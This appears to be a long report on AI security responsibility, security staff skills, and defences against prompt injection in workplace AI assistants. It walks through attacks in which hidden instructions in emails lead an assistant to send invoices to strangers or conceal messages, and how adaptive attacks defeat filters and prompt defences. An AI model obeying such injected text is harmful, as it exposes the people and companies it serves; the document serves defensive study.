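The Act's main cybersecurity duty falls on builders. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems need an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout their lives, including measures against poisoned data and models, inputs designed to mislead a model, and breaches of confidentiality.

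The "provider" must meet this duty, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. An ordinary company can become a provider this way. If it uses a rented model to build a tool for screening job applicants, as in the hiring tests by Roy and colleagues, it is responsible for the tool's security even though it can't retrain the model. A company that only uses someone else's high-risk system has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee it. An ordinary email assistant would usually not count as high-risk.

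Lawmakers have also postponed the duty. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an online edition of *Article 15*. Companies that buy such systems before the duty applies can still write the same requirements into their contracts.

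The Act treats models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, analyse Article 15 alongside Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, and find legal problems and shortcomings in both. The separation fits the technical facts reasonably well, because a supplier could protect its model properly and a customer could still connect it to a payment system without safeguards.

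TS 104 223, a voluntary specification of baseline security requirements from the European standards body ETSI, covers a wider range of AI systems. It addresses developers, the organisations that operate AI systems and those that control the data. The NCSC aligned its advice on prompt injection with the specification, and it also divides the work. It advises that the whole organisation should know some risk will remain whatever product it buys, that builders should limit what the system can do, and that somebody should watch the logs. In most large companies, only watching the logs would clearly belong to the security operations centre.

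In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers far fewer companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable ones. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. They should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.

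The six companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties.

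The accord places no duties on the company with the email assistant and may give it little protection. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the executives agreed to the accord but did not sign it. A Copilot customer therefore has no commitment from Microsoft under the accord, although OpenAI, which supplies models for Copilot, did sign. The duties described here fall on organisations, and each one decides which department does the work. That decision can be awkward if a CISO fears personal liability for systems that other departments control.

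### Who has responsibility now

The most direct survey of this question comes from a vendor. Acuvity (2025), which sold AI security products, published the results that October, and Proofpoint, another security company, later reissued them under its own name. Over 275 security and technology leaders in the United States answered online in August and September 2025, from organisations with between 500 and more than 10,000 employees. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) gives the question as "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" and allowed one answer:

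| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Chief information officer (CIO) or IT organisation | 29% |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% |
| CISO or security organisation | 14.5% |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% |
| Shared responsibility | 10.1% |

Proofpoint describes this as CIOs controlling AI security decisions while CISOs rank fourth, but the question was about responsibility, not control over decisions. With about 275 answers, chance alone could move the CISO figure by about four percentage points either way, so the order of the data officer, the infrastructure team and the CISO means little. The gap between CIOs and CISOs is probably too large to be due to chance.

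Proofpoint's survey might still overstate how far the work has moved away from security staff. In many companies the CISO reports to the CIO, so a respondent could name the CIO's organisation and include the security team in it. Some companies have no CISO. In a Deloitte survey conducted between December 2025 and February 2026, 49% of 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue reported having a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. Proofpoint also doesn't say how many respondents were CIOs, who may be more likely to name their own department.

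Another table in the report gives reason for caution about the whole survey. Proofpoint labels a question about likely AI incidents as single-answer, but the shares add up to about 301%, so respondents must have been able to choose several answers. The shares for the question about responsibility add up to about 98%, which fits a single-answer question apart from a small unexplained remainder.

The decision-makers ISG asked most often described the security team as a co-owner in delivering AI, while only a tenth of Acuvity's respondents chose shared responsibility. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since ISG asked what part the security team plays and Acuvity asked which one party has primary responsibility. In the same company, the CIO could answer to the board for the email assistant while the security team does all the testing and has a vote on whether to launch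 it.

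## Do existing security skills carry over

Security staff will probably do much of the testing and monitoring of the email assistant, whoever answers to the board for it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers expect them to manage once they have learned something about AI, while Schulhoff expects many of them to overlook what a user can trick a model into doing. Researchers have been asking security staff and model developers about attacks on AI since at least 2020. Most of their studies record what those people know or worry about, which is easier to measure than how well they do the work.

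### Interviews at 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and their Microsoft colleagues interviewed 28 organisations with fairly mature machine learning projects. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Twenty-two of the organisations were in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, so the group was probably more careful than average.

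Even so, few of the organizations were ready to secure their machine learning systems. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28, but its findings and table agree on 22 of 25.) Five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst said the main threats were targeted phishing and malware, and that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

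Many analysts also assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that analysts who know mostly traditional software expect a library from Google or Facebook to have been through security testing, and that they carried this assumption over to machine learning, where it was wrong. Their paper gives better evidence than Schulhoff's anecdotes do that ordinary experience can mislead security staff, although it doesn't count how many analysts made the mistake.

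The interviews give less support to Schulhoff's belief that AI people already know better. The five organisations with working knowledge were counted as whole organisations, so in most of the other 23, the developer who built the models presumably lacked it too. Schulhoff would reply that he means researchers who have studied attacks, and few of these developers had.

### What model builders knew about security

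In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 machine learning practitioners at European start-ups and had them draw their projects and the possible threats. The practitioners often confused attacks on models with ordinary security. One might start a sentence by describing an input that fools a model and end it talking about cryptographic keys. More than a third felt unsure about the subject. Of the 14 who gave details of their education, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning and six had attended them on security.

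This confusion can lead a company to the wrong defence, because protecting the keys does not stop a crafted input from fooling a model. But the participants also tended to think about whole workflows, whereas most academic work on attacks considers one model in isolation. The Carnegie Mellon researchers want testers to think this way, and the start-up developers tended to do so without much security training.

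A larger survey measured how rarely the different kinds of knowledge go together. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, received anonymous answers from 139 practitioners, most of them in machine learning jobs:

| Knowledge that respondents said they had | Share |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | 82% |
| Security | 34.5% |
| Adversarial machine learning | 28.7% |
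| All three | 17.3% |

These shares are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower. A company that wanted one employee with all three kinds of knowledge would have had few candidates, even among people who already worked with models.

Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about individual attacks, but concern is a weak sign of skill. Grosse and colleagues included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents were much less concerned about it than about the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

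They also had little chance to learn from experience. About 17% said somebody had got around one of their AI systems, but when asked for details, only five people described an incident that Grosse and colleagues could classify as an attack on a learning system. In one of these cases, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation and delayed or sabotaged the labelling. Other respondents described ordinary incidents, such as intruders using company computers to mine cryptocurrency.

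All three studies concern an earlier kind of AI system. In 2020 most of the organisations built models with toolkits, and when asked which attack would hurt them most, their most common answer was poisoned training data. The company with the email assistant rents its model, and an attacker only needs to write to it. That has made attacks easier to practise for both outsiders and security staff. Microsoft's red team found that simple prompts usually worked better than mathematical methods. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for a catalogue of attacks on machine learning in the style of ATT&CK, and MITRE's ATLAS now provides one. They also found that organisations lacked response playbooks, the written procedures that a SOC follows during an incident, and some SOC staff are still asking for those.

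### What SOC staff say now

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, mainly about using language models in SOC work. Participants rated five risks of using them, such as invented answers and leaked data. The researchers deliberately left attacks on the model off the list, but many participants brought up prompt injection and poisoned data and were strongly concerned about them. One analyst stressed that no reliable defence against prompt injection exists yet.

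That is very different from "futuristic", but the two groups of interviewees are not comparable. Thurner and colleagues accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models, and volunteers for such a study are likely to be more interested in the subject than their coworkers.

Some existing security skills carried over to AI products. One red team member found a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to sensitive information, including every employee's salary. This was an ordinary permissions problem, and finding it took no research into adversarial prompts. Another red team member warned that a model on the company's own servers is still a target, and asked for "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks".

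Other answers suggest gaps in understanding. One security engineer rated the risk of attack as high for publicly accessible models and lower for private ones. That makes sense for jailbreaks but less so for indirect prompt injection, which can reach a private model through the logs it reads. Another engineer, who used language models daily, said, "I don't fully understand LLMs."

An analyst can investigate a mail server without knowing how its code works, so a partial understanding of language models may be enough for much of the job. But Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants, who are experts in SOC work but not in language models, may blame the wrong cause for some failures. For example, if the email assistant gives an employee the wrong bank details for a supplier, an analyst who takes this for one of the model's usual errors may close the ticket without looking for the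 stranger's email that supplied the false account number.

### Whether a security background helps

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning was not. At first, this seems to favour security staff.

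The difference is too small to rely on. For the two measures of security background, education and work experience, the probability of seeing so strong a link if there were no real one was 1.7% and 3.5%. For the two measures of machine learning background, it was 5.6% and 10.1%. The usual cut-off of 5% falls between the two pairs. The study reports six such comparisons, and a common correction for this lowers the cut-off to about 0.8%, which neither security result meets. Ten of the 12 participants had worked with machine learning, so only two people without that experience were available for comparison. Kakkad and colleagues also recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, where many attendees would be concerned about attacks.

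### How large the shortage is

Security leaders say they lack expertise. Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey in which 300 senior security and IT executives at US organisations with at least 3,000 employees answered the question "What are your 2 biggest barriers to securing your AI ecosystem today?"

| Barrier | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Lack of internal expertise | 50% |
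| Limited visibility into AI use | 48% |
| Lack of dedicated AI security tools | 36% |
| Unclear methods for testing AI | 30% |
| Budget | 17% |

Pentera, which sells security testing, concludes that the difficulties are "foundational, not budget-driven". The question doesn't quite support that, because each executive could choose only two barriers, and anyone with three serious problems had to leave one out. Expertise also costs money, so a CISO who can't afford a specialist could reasonably choose "lack of internal expertise". Still, the result suggests that most of these executives wouldn't expect a larger budget alone to solve the problem quickly. Unclear testing methods, which 30% chose, are a further difficulty, because even a good penetration tester needs some agreement on what a proper test of an AI system includes.

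The word "expertise" is vague. The staff might lack knowledge of models, cloud permissions or the company's own AI projects. Wider surveys are even less specific. Pentera compares its result with a 2025 workforce study by ISC2, a professional association, in which 41% of 16,029 practitioners named AI as a pressing skill need. Some of them may have meant using AI for defence rather than securing AI systems.

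O'Reilly, which sells technical training, surveyed more than 1,300 IT professionals about security skills in 2024. According to SecureWorld, 33.9% reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly for new weaknesses such as prompt injection. More of them, 38.9%, reported a shortage of cloud security skills, although companies had been using cloud services for almost two decades. A large shortage is therefore poor evidence that a skill is unfamiliar to security staff, because demand can grow faster than training even for work the profession has long known how to do.

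O'Reilly's September 2026 survey had a smaller and more specialised sample of 209 security professionals, so it is a poor guide to whether that shortage has grown or shrunk. Markovic (2026) reports in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* that 49% of respondents were concerned about data leaking through commercial AI tools and 11% about prompt injection. Mike Loukides, who wrote *The State of AI Security* (2026) for O'Reilly, considers the 11% too low and cites a study that found hidden text aimed at AI systems in about 1% of CVs. He may be right, but if a company has no AI system that reads outside text and can act on it, its security staff have good reason to worry more about employees pasting customer records into chatbots.

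Executives were more pessimistic when asked a broader question. PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, and half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in preparedness (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). Those attacks include poisoned data and misleading inputs as well as prompt injection, and a person can feel unprepared for an attack without expecting it soon.

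Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who promote their own framework for planning AI defences, surveyed more than 300 security professionals. In *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, Zeltser (2026) writes that respondents worried most about the credentials an agent acts with and the prompts, retrieved content and memory it works from. Almost nobody mentioned AI-generated code, although it was the AI asset they most often had. Zeltser thinks they may trust their existing code-scanning tools to cover it, or may not have given it much thought. If trust is the reason, security staff are most comfortable with AI when it produces something they already know how to inspect.

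### Four jobs around one assistant

"Security skills" covers several professions, and the email assistant asks something different of each. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed 12 gaps between ordinary software security and the security of machine learning, including logging, red teaming, scoring, forensics and repair. A similar comparison for the assistant, by job, looks like this:

| Job | Already knows | Carries over | Has to learn |
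|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Getting past logins, filters and permissions | Finding out what a tricked model could reach; attacking the software around it | Writing adversarial prompts and adapting them after a refusal; sampling the model's behaviour to measure a success rate |
| SOC analyst | Reading logs, sorting alerts, containing incidents | Reconstructing events; suspending accounts | Reading logs of prompts and tool calls; finding the text that led to an action |
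| Application security engineer | Reviewing designs; following user input through code | Treating outside text and the model's output as hostile | Tracing untrusted text through retrieved documents, summaries and memory |
| Risk manager | Estimating likelihood and damage; recording residual risk | Getting an executive to accept a risk or pay to reduce it | Judging severity when no patch is coming and the success rate can change |

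Writing adversarial prompts is probably the easier of the penetration tester's two new skills, at least to a basic standard, because testers already know how to vary an attack. The other skill, measuring a success rate, conflicts with their habit of stopping once an attack works. Suppose a hostile email succeeds 2% of the time. If testers keep sending it until it works and then report one success over the number of tries, they will report an average rate of about 8%, because the few who succeed early report very high rates, such as 33% for a success on the third attempt. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the number of attempts in advance and sending them all. Anyone can learn this rule in a few minutes, but it only helps testers who know they need to measure a rate.

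Most of a SOC analyst's difficulty is in getting the right records. Suppose a customer complains at noon that a stranger has its invoices. The mail log and the tool-call log both show that the company's AI assistant sent them at 9:04. Only the full prompt shows that the emails the assistant was summarizing that morning included one from a stranger with a hidden instruction. If the company kept just the employee's question and the assistant's answer, the analyst can't find the cause. Siva Kumar and colleagues described machine learning systems as "illegible" to security analysts for this kind of reason, and wanted developers to log high-impact activities and send the logs to the tools analysts already use.

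Full prompts contain copies of every message the assistant read, so a log that keeps them needs restricted access and a deletion date, much like a mailbox. The analyst also has to interpret a replay carefully, because the email may have caused the theft even if the same prompt produces a harmless summary the second time.

Application security engineers already trace untrusted text through ordinary software. Their tools can mark a value that comes from a user, follow it through the code and warn if it reaches a dangerous command. When the code checks or converts the value properly, the tool removes the mark. With a language model, the engineer has to mark everything the model writes after reading outside text, and no check is reliable enough to justify removing the mark. If an AI assistant saves a summary of a stranger's email to its memory on Monday, an instruction in that summary could also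 affect a task on Friday that involves no outside mail, and an engineer who examined only Friday's emails would not find the cause.

A risk manager can still calculate expected loss in the usual way but should be wary of the numbers that go into it. If a company expects 100 hostile emails a year, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $20,000, the expected loss is $40,000. A guardrail that halves the success rate would reduce this to $20,000, while a rule that limits what the assistant can send might cut the cost of each success to $500 and the expected loss to $1,000. If attackers then find wording that works half the time, the expected loss rises to $500,000 with the guardrail, assuming it still halves the rate, and to $25,000 with the rule alone. For ordinary flaws, a manager can often treat the likelihood of success as fairly stable until the patch arrives. With adversarial prompts,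 one new phrase can change it overnight, so a limit on damage deserves more weight than an equal reduction in the measured success rate.

None of the four has to become a machine learning researcher to do this. The penetration tester has the most to learn and needs the most practice. That is more consistent with Schulhoff's emphasis on testing than with his doubts about security staff in general. It also fits the split between the two red-teaming literatures.

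### Courses and credentials

The better-known training and credentials mostly treat AI as an addition to an existing security job. ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) requires candidates to hold either CISM or CISSP, two established security credentials. It covers AI governance, AI risk, and AI technologies and controls, which suits risk managers and perhaps CISOs. But the exam is multiple-choice, so passing it doesn't show that someone can trick an AI assistant into disclosing an invoice, or can tell from a log that someone else has done so.

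The training company SANS offers penetration testers a course called SEC536, "Adversarial AI - Penetration Testing AI Systems". The title places attacks on AI within penetration testing, as the Carnegie Mellon researchers would, rather than in a separate profession.

The US government's NICE framework, which NIST maintains, provides a common vocabulary for cybersecurity jobs and the knowledge they require. It lists AI security as a competency area, alongside areas like cloud security and cryptography. The description covers protecting AI from attack, containing the AI a company uses, and dealing with AI that is malicious or has malicious users. An employer who asks for this competency could therefore get someone who knows how to defend against AI-written phishing but has never tested a chatbot. A job advertisement would be more useful if it named the tasks, such as running adaptive tests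 against an agent.

Companies that sell training have reason to describe the shortage as serious and their courses as the answer. O'Reilly, which sells continuous learning, called certifications such as CISSP "crucial" when it announced the 2024 survey, but it also sensibly recommended continuous learning beyond exam preparation.

### Whether training improves results

Attendance, exam passes and student satisfaction don't show whether a course makes anyone better at the work. The student half of the study by Kakkad and colleagues shows how easily an evaluation can miss this. They built two capture-the-flag challenges, in which players who solve a problem receive a hidden piece of text as proof. In the first, students trained a small product classifier on sentences they entered. In the second, they played a corrupt bakery employee and fed false data to the bakery's ordering chatbot until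 it could no longer identify the best-selling cookie.

Fifteen students took part, recruited as security or capture-the-flag enthusiasts. Only one had previously learned about adversarial machine learning from such challenges, while nine had learned about attacks on websites. After the exercise, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. As a group, they were also more positive about using the challenges to learn about machine learning, but agreed slightly less that the challenges are good for learning security.

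Kakkad and colleagues measured the students' attitudes, not whether they could find or fix a weakness in another system. The study had no comparison group, and the students who volunteered already liked this kind of exercise. The challenge also taught data poisoning on a small classifier, which is quite different from writing a hostile email to an assistant that runs on a rented language model.

Pentera reports that 80% of executives at organisations that run penetration tests every quarter were somewhat or very confident of defending their AI systems, compared with 71% of executives at organisations that test once a year. That confidence may be misplaced, the tests may not have included any AI, and companies that test often may be better at security in other ways.

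The case of the security engineer at DEF CON is a better measure of performance, because judges assessed his reports before and after they explained what they wanted. His reports improved, but nobody knows how he would have done if he had kept trying alone.

A randomized trial could reuse the fake-invoice test for guardrails to compare trained and untrained testers. Researchers would train a randomly chosen half of a group of similar penetration testers and count how many in each half extract the invoice. If 40% of the untrained testers succeeded and training raised this to 60%, the trial would need about 97 testers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If training doubled the rate to 80%, about 23 in each group would be enough. Few companies have that many penetration testers, but a large training provider could recruit them from its waiting list and use those still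 waiting as the comparison group.

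## Which controls work and how many organisations use them

Better testers help little unless the company can act on what they find. It can try to make hostile emails work less often, by buying a filter or renting a more resistant model, or it can limit the damage when one works. A company that relies on a filter mainly needs someone who can choose, test and tune it. To limit the damage, it needs people who understand permissions and data flows, and who can tell the finance department that its email assistant will do less than the department hoped.

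### Attacks that adapt to the defence

The strongest evidence against relying on a filter comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four are separate filters, and two run a hidden check that an injected instruction would tend to disrupt.

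Developers had mostly tested their defences with fixed lists of known attacks, or with automated attacks designed for something else. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. Their software tried a prompt, scored the result, and used the score to write the next prompt. It did this in three ways: by calculating which changes to the text would help, by training a model to write better attacks, and by keeping the best prompts and varying them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

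| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a second model from repeating a secret key | near zero | every case tested |

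Three of the four filters, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

A company is unlikely to see these rates in its own mailbox. The attackers had plenty of computing power and time, and in the filter tests they saw the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger emailing the finance department gets no such feedback, but could buy the same filter and practise on it. Schulhoff, one of the authors, sells red teaming, but Google's researchers had little commercial reason to exaggerate the weakness of a Google product.

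Many of the successful prompts resembled routine office instructions, so a filter that caught them would also block a lot of genuine mail. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks because they are easy to add. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model that already resisted more than 90% of fixed attacks on its own. PIGuard stopped the remaining fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Few finance departments would accept that loss. Other filters may raise fewer false alarms, so a buyer should measure the loss before signing a contract.

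### How well newer models resist

Choosing a different model can help more than adding a filter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to trick 13 models through emails, web pages, code and other content. Every model failed at times, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a fake marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

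Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks used in its competitions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of tricking that model in one attempt and a 1.0% chance in 15. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2% in 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as similar to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test it reported. Anthropic published these comparisons of its own products, but Gray Swan ran the benchmark.

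The benchmark's attacks are fixed. For coding tasks, Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from experience, and it recently trained a stronger version. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models were allowed to reason before answering:

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with Anthropic's injection filter |
|---|---|---|---|
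| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 was fairly safe against the weaker attacker but almost defenceless against the stronger one, Shade. The filter helped a great deal, but Shade still succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic regards this as a stress test because Shade had practised on the same scenarios, which a real attacker can rarely do.

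In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A separate safeguard, meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, redirects suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. It redirected about 64% of the requests, and none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Customers who pay for the more resistant model may therefore get the less resistant one for some of their work, and their testers need to record which model answered.

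Scores also go out of date quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack worked. It also reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the benchmark included new attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. In Anthropic's September browser test, Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on resisted every attack in 110 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.7%. The attacks had also been developed against an older model.

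Models have still become harder to trick. In February, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of tricking Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through the screen, or 57.1% with safeguards. In September, an attacker with the same number of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios.

Repeated attempts also help attackers somewhat less than the simple formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites results for Opus 4.5 in which Shade succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, Shade would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The difference is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others.

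If the company with the email assistant uses a good model, a casual attack is unlikely to work, but an attacker who sends enough emails or adapts them skilfully may still succeed.

### A million prompts a day

If filters and models sometimes fail, the SOC can watch for attacks instead. Suppose a company's AI systems receive one million prompts a day, of which 100 are hostile. The SOC's detector catches 99% of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, or about 10,100 alerts a day, so only about 1% are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 840 hours, which would occupy 105 analysts for an eight-hour shift.

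Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Ordinary prompts outnumber hostile ones by 10,000 to one, so the detector produces far more false alarms than real alerts even though it is accurate. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one real alert. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. If attackers adapted so that the detector caught only a tenth of their prompts, the SOC would have ten real alerts among roughly 10,000.

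The company could block flagged prompts automatically, without analysts, but it would then refuse about 10,000 legitimate requests a day. That may be tolerable when an employee can rephrase a question, but less so when an agent is processing orders overnight.

A better option is to alert only when a flagged prompt leads to a risky action, such as sending mail to an address the company has never used. Suppose this happens after 0.5% of the false alarms and 2% of the hostile prompts the detector catches. The SOC would get about 52 alerts a day, two of them real. That is still a low share, but one analyst could check them all in under five hours, and both real alerts would be attacks that had worked. This approach needs the tool-call logs and someone to decide which actions count as risky.

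### Limiting what the assistant can do

David C tells companies to be wary of any vendor who claims to stop prompt injection and prefers safeguards in ordinary software outside the model.

Least privilege is the most familiar of these. It starts with a list of the tasks the assistant has to do. Suppose the finance department wants it to summarise incoming mail and remind customers about late payments. The IT staff would let it read only the accounts mailbox. They would replace the general send-mail tool with one that can only send a standard reminder to addresses already in the customer database. They would also give the assistant its own account, so that the SOC could see what it did and suspend it without locking out an employee. Even if the model then followed a hidden instruction to send invoices to a stranger, it would have no tool for doing so. The restrictions also mean that the assistant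 can't answer an unusual question or write to a new customer, and somebody has to update its permissions whenever the work changes.

A system called Progent automates part of this by checking each tool call against written rules before the call runs. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work and banking. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes a repeat of the test with a small open model, in which the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded even less often, at 2.6%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tried only one handwritten attack template. A language model writes Progent's rules, so somebody should check them.

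Companies can also separate untrusted content from powerful tools. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. For example, an assistant may have permission to send mail from an employee's account. Once it opens a stranger's message, the software withdraws that permission, because a stranger wouldn't have it. The restriction must also apply when a model processes any summary the assistant writes of the message, since the summary may contain the stranger's instruction. Security researchers described a similar rule for ordinary computer systems in the 1970s.

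This is a strong protection, but it rules out many of the tasks people want an assistant for, such as reading the day's mail and forwarding operational messages to the chief of staff.

Human approval can make some of these tasks possible again. The software pauses before a risky action and shows the employee the recipient, the text and the attachments. It should take these details from the tool call rather than from the model's description, which may be misleading if the model has been tricked. In most of the scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted only if the assistant's reply concealed the harm.

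Approving every action takes time and attention. If the assistant proposes 200 actions a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the employee spends more than an hour a day on approvals. If one action in 2,000 is hostile, they will see one about every ten working days, and by then they may be approving everything without reading it. Requiring approval only for payments, new recipients and other actions that are hard to undo makes more sense. Anthropic has gone further in its coding agent, which by default uses a classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. This saves time, but an attacker can try to trick the classifier as well.

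Employees can reduce the risk by giving narrower instructions. In *AutoDojo*'s simulated banking tasks, adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the action. "Pay this invoice from our usual supplier" is safer than "deal with whatever this email asks for", but the employee has to read the email first to know what to ask for.

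### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is an attempt to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich proposed it in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It follows individual pieces of data through a task, instead of granting or refusing permissions for the whole task as Schulhoff first described it. For the request to forward operational messages to the chief of staff, it would work roughly like this:

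1. One model sees the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches today's messages, asks whether each one is operational, and forwards those that are.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs to know what a message is about, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return an answer, such as yes or no.
4. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with who may see it. The chief of staff's address comes from the employee, and the text of a message comes from its sender.
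5. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's rules. It allows mail to an address the employee supplied, and refuses to send invoices to an address that came from a stranger's message.

The stranger's hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which can't send mail or change the program. The instruction can still make that model give a wrong answer, so the chief of staff may receive junk or miss something important.

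With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same model without protection. None of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which would increase the model bill by about as much. Developers also have to rebuild the agent around it, and the company has to write the rules. Open-ended requests are especially hard to handle, because the first model has to plan the work before the system has read any of the emails.

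CaMeL can also leak information indirectly. If a program visits an outside website only when a private message contains a certain word, the website's owner can learn from the visit that the word was there. CaMeL's designers demonstrated leaks of this general kind. The labels are also reliable only if the system knows where text came from. If an employee copies a stranger's text into the request, the system treats it as the employee's own.

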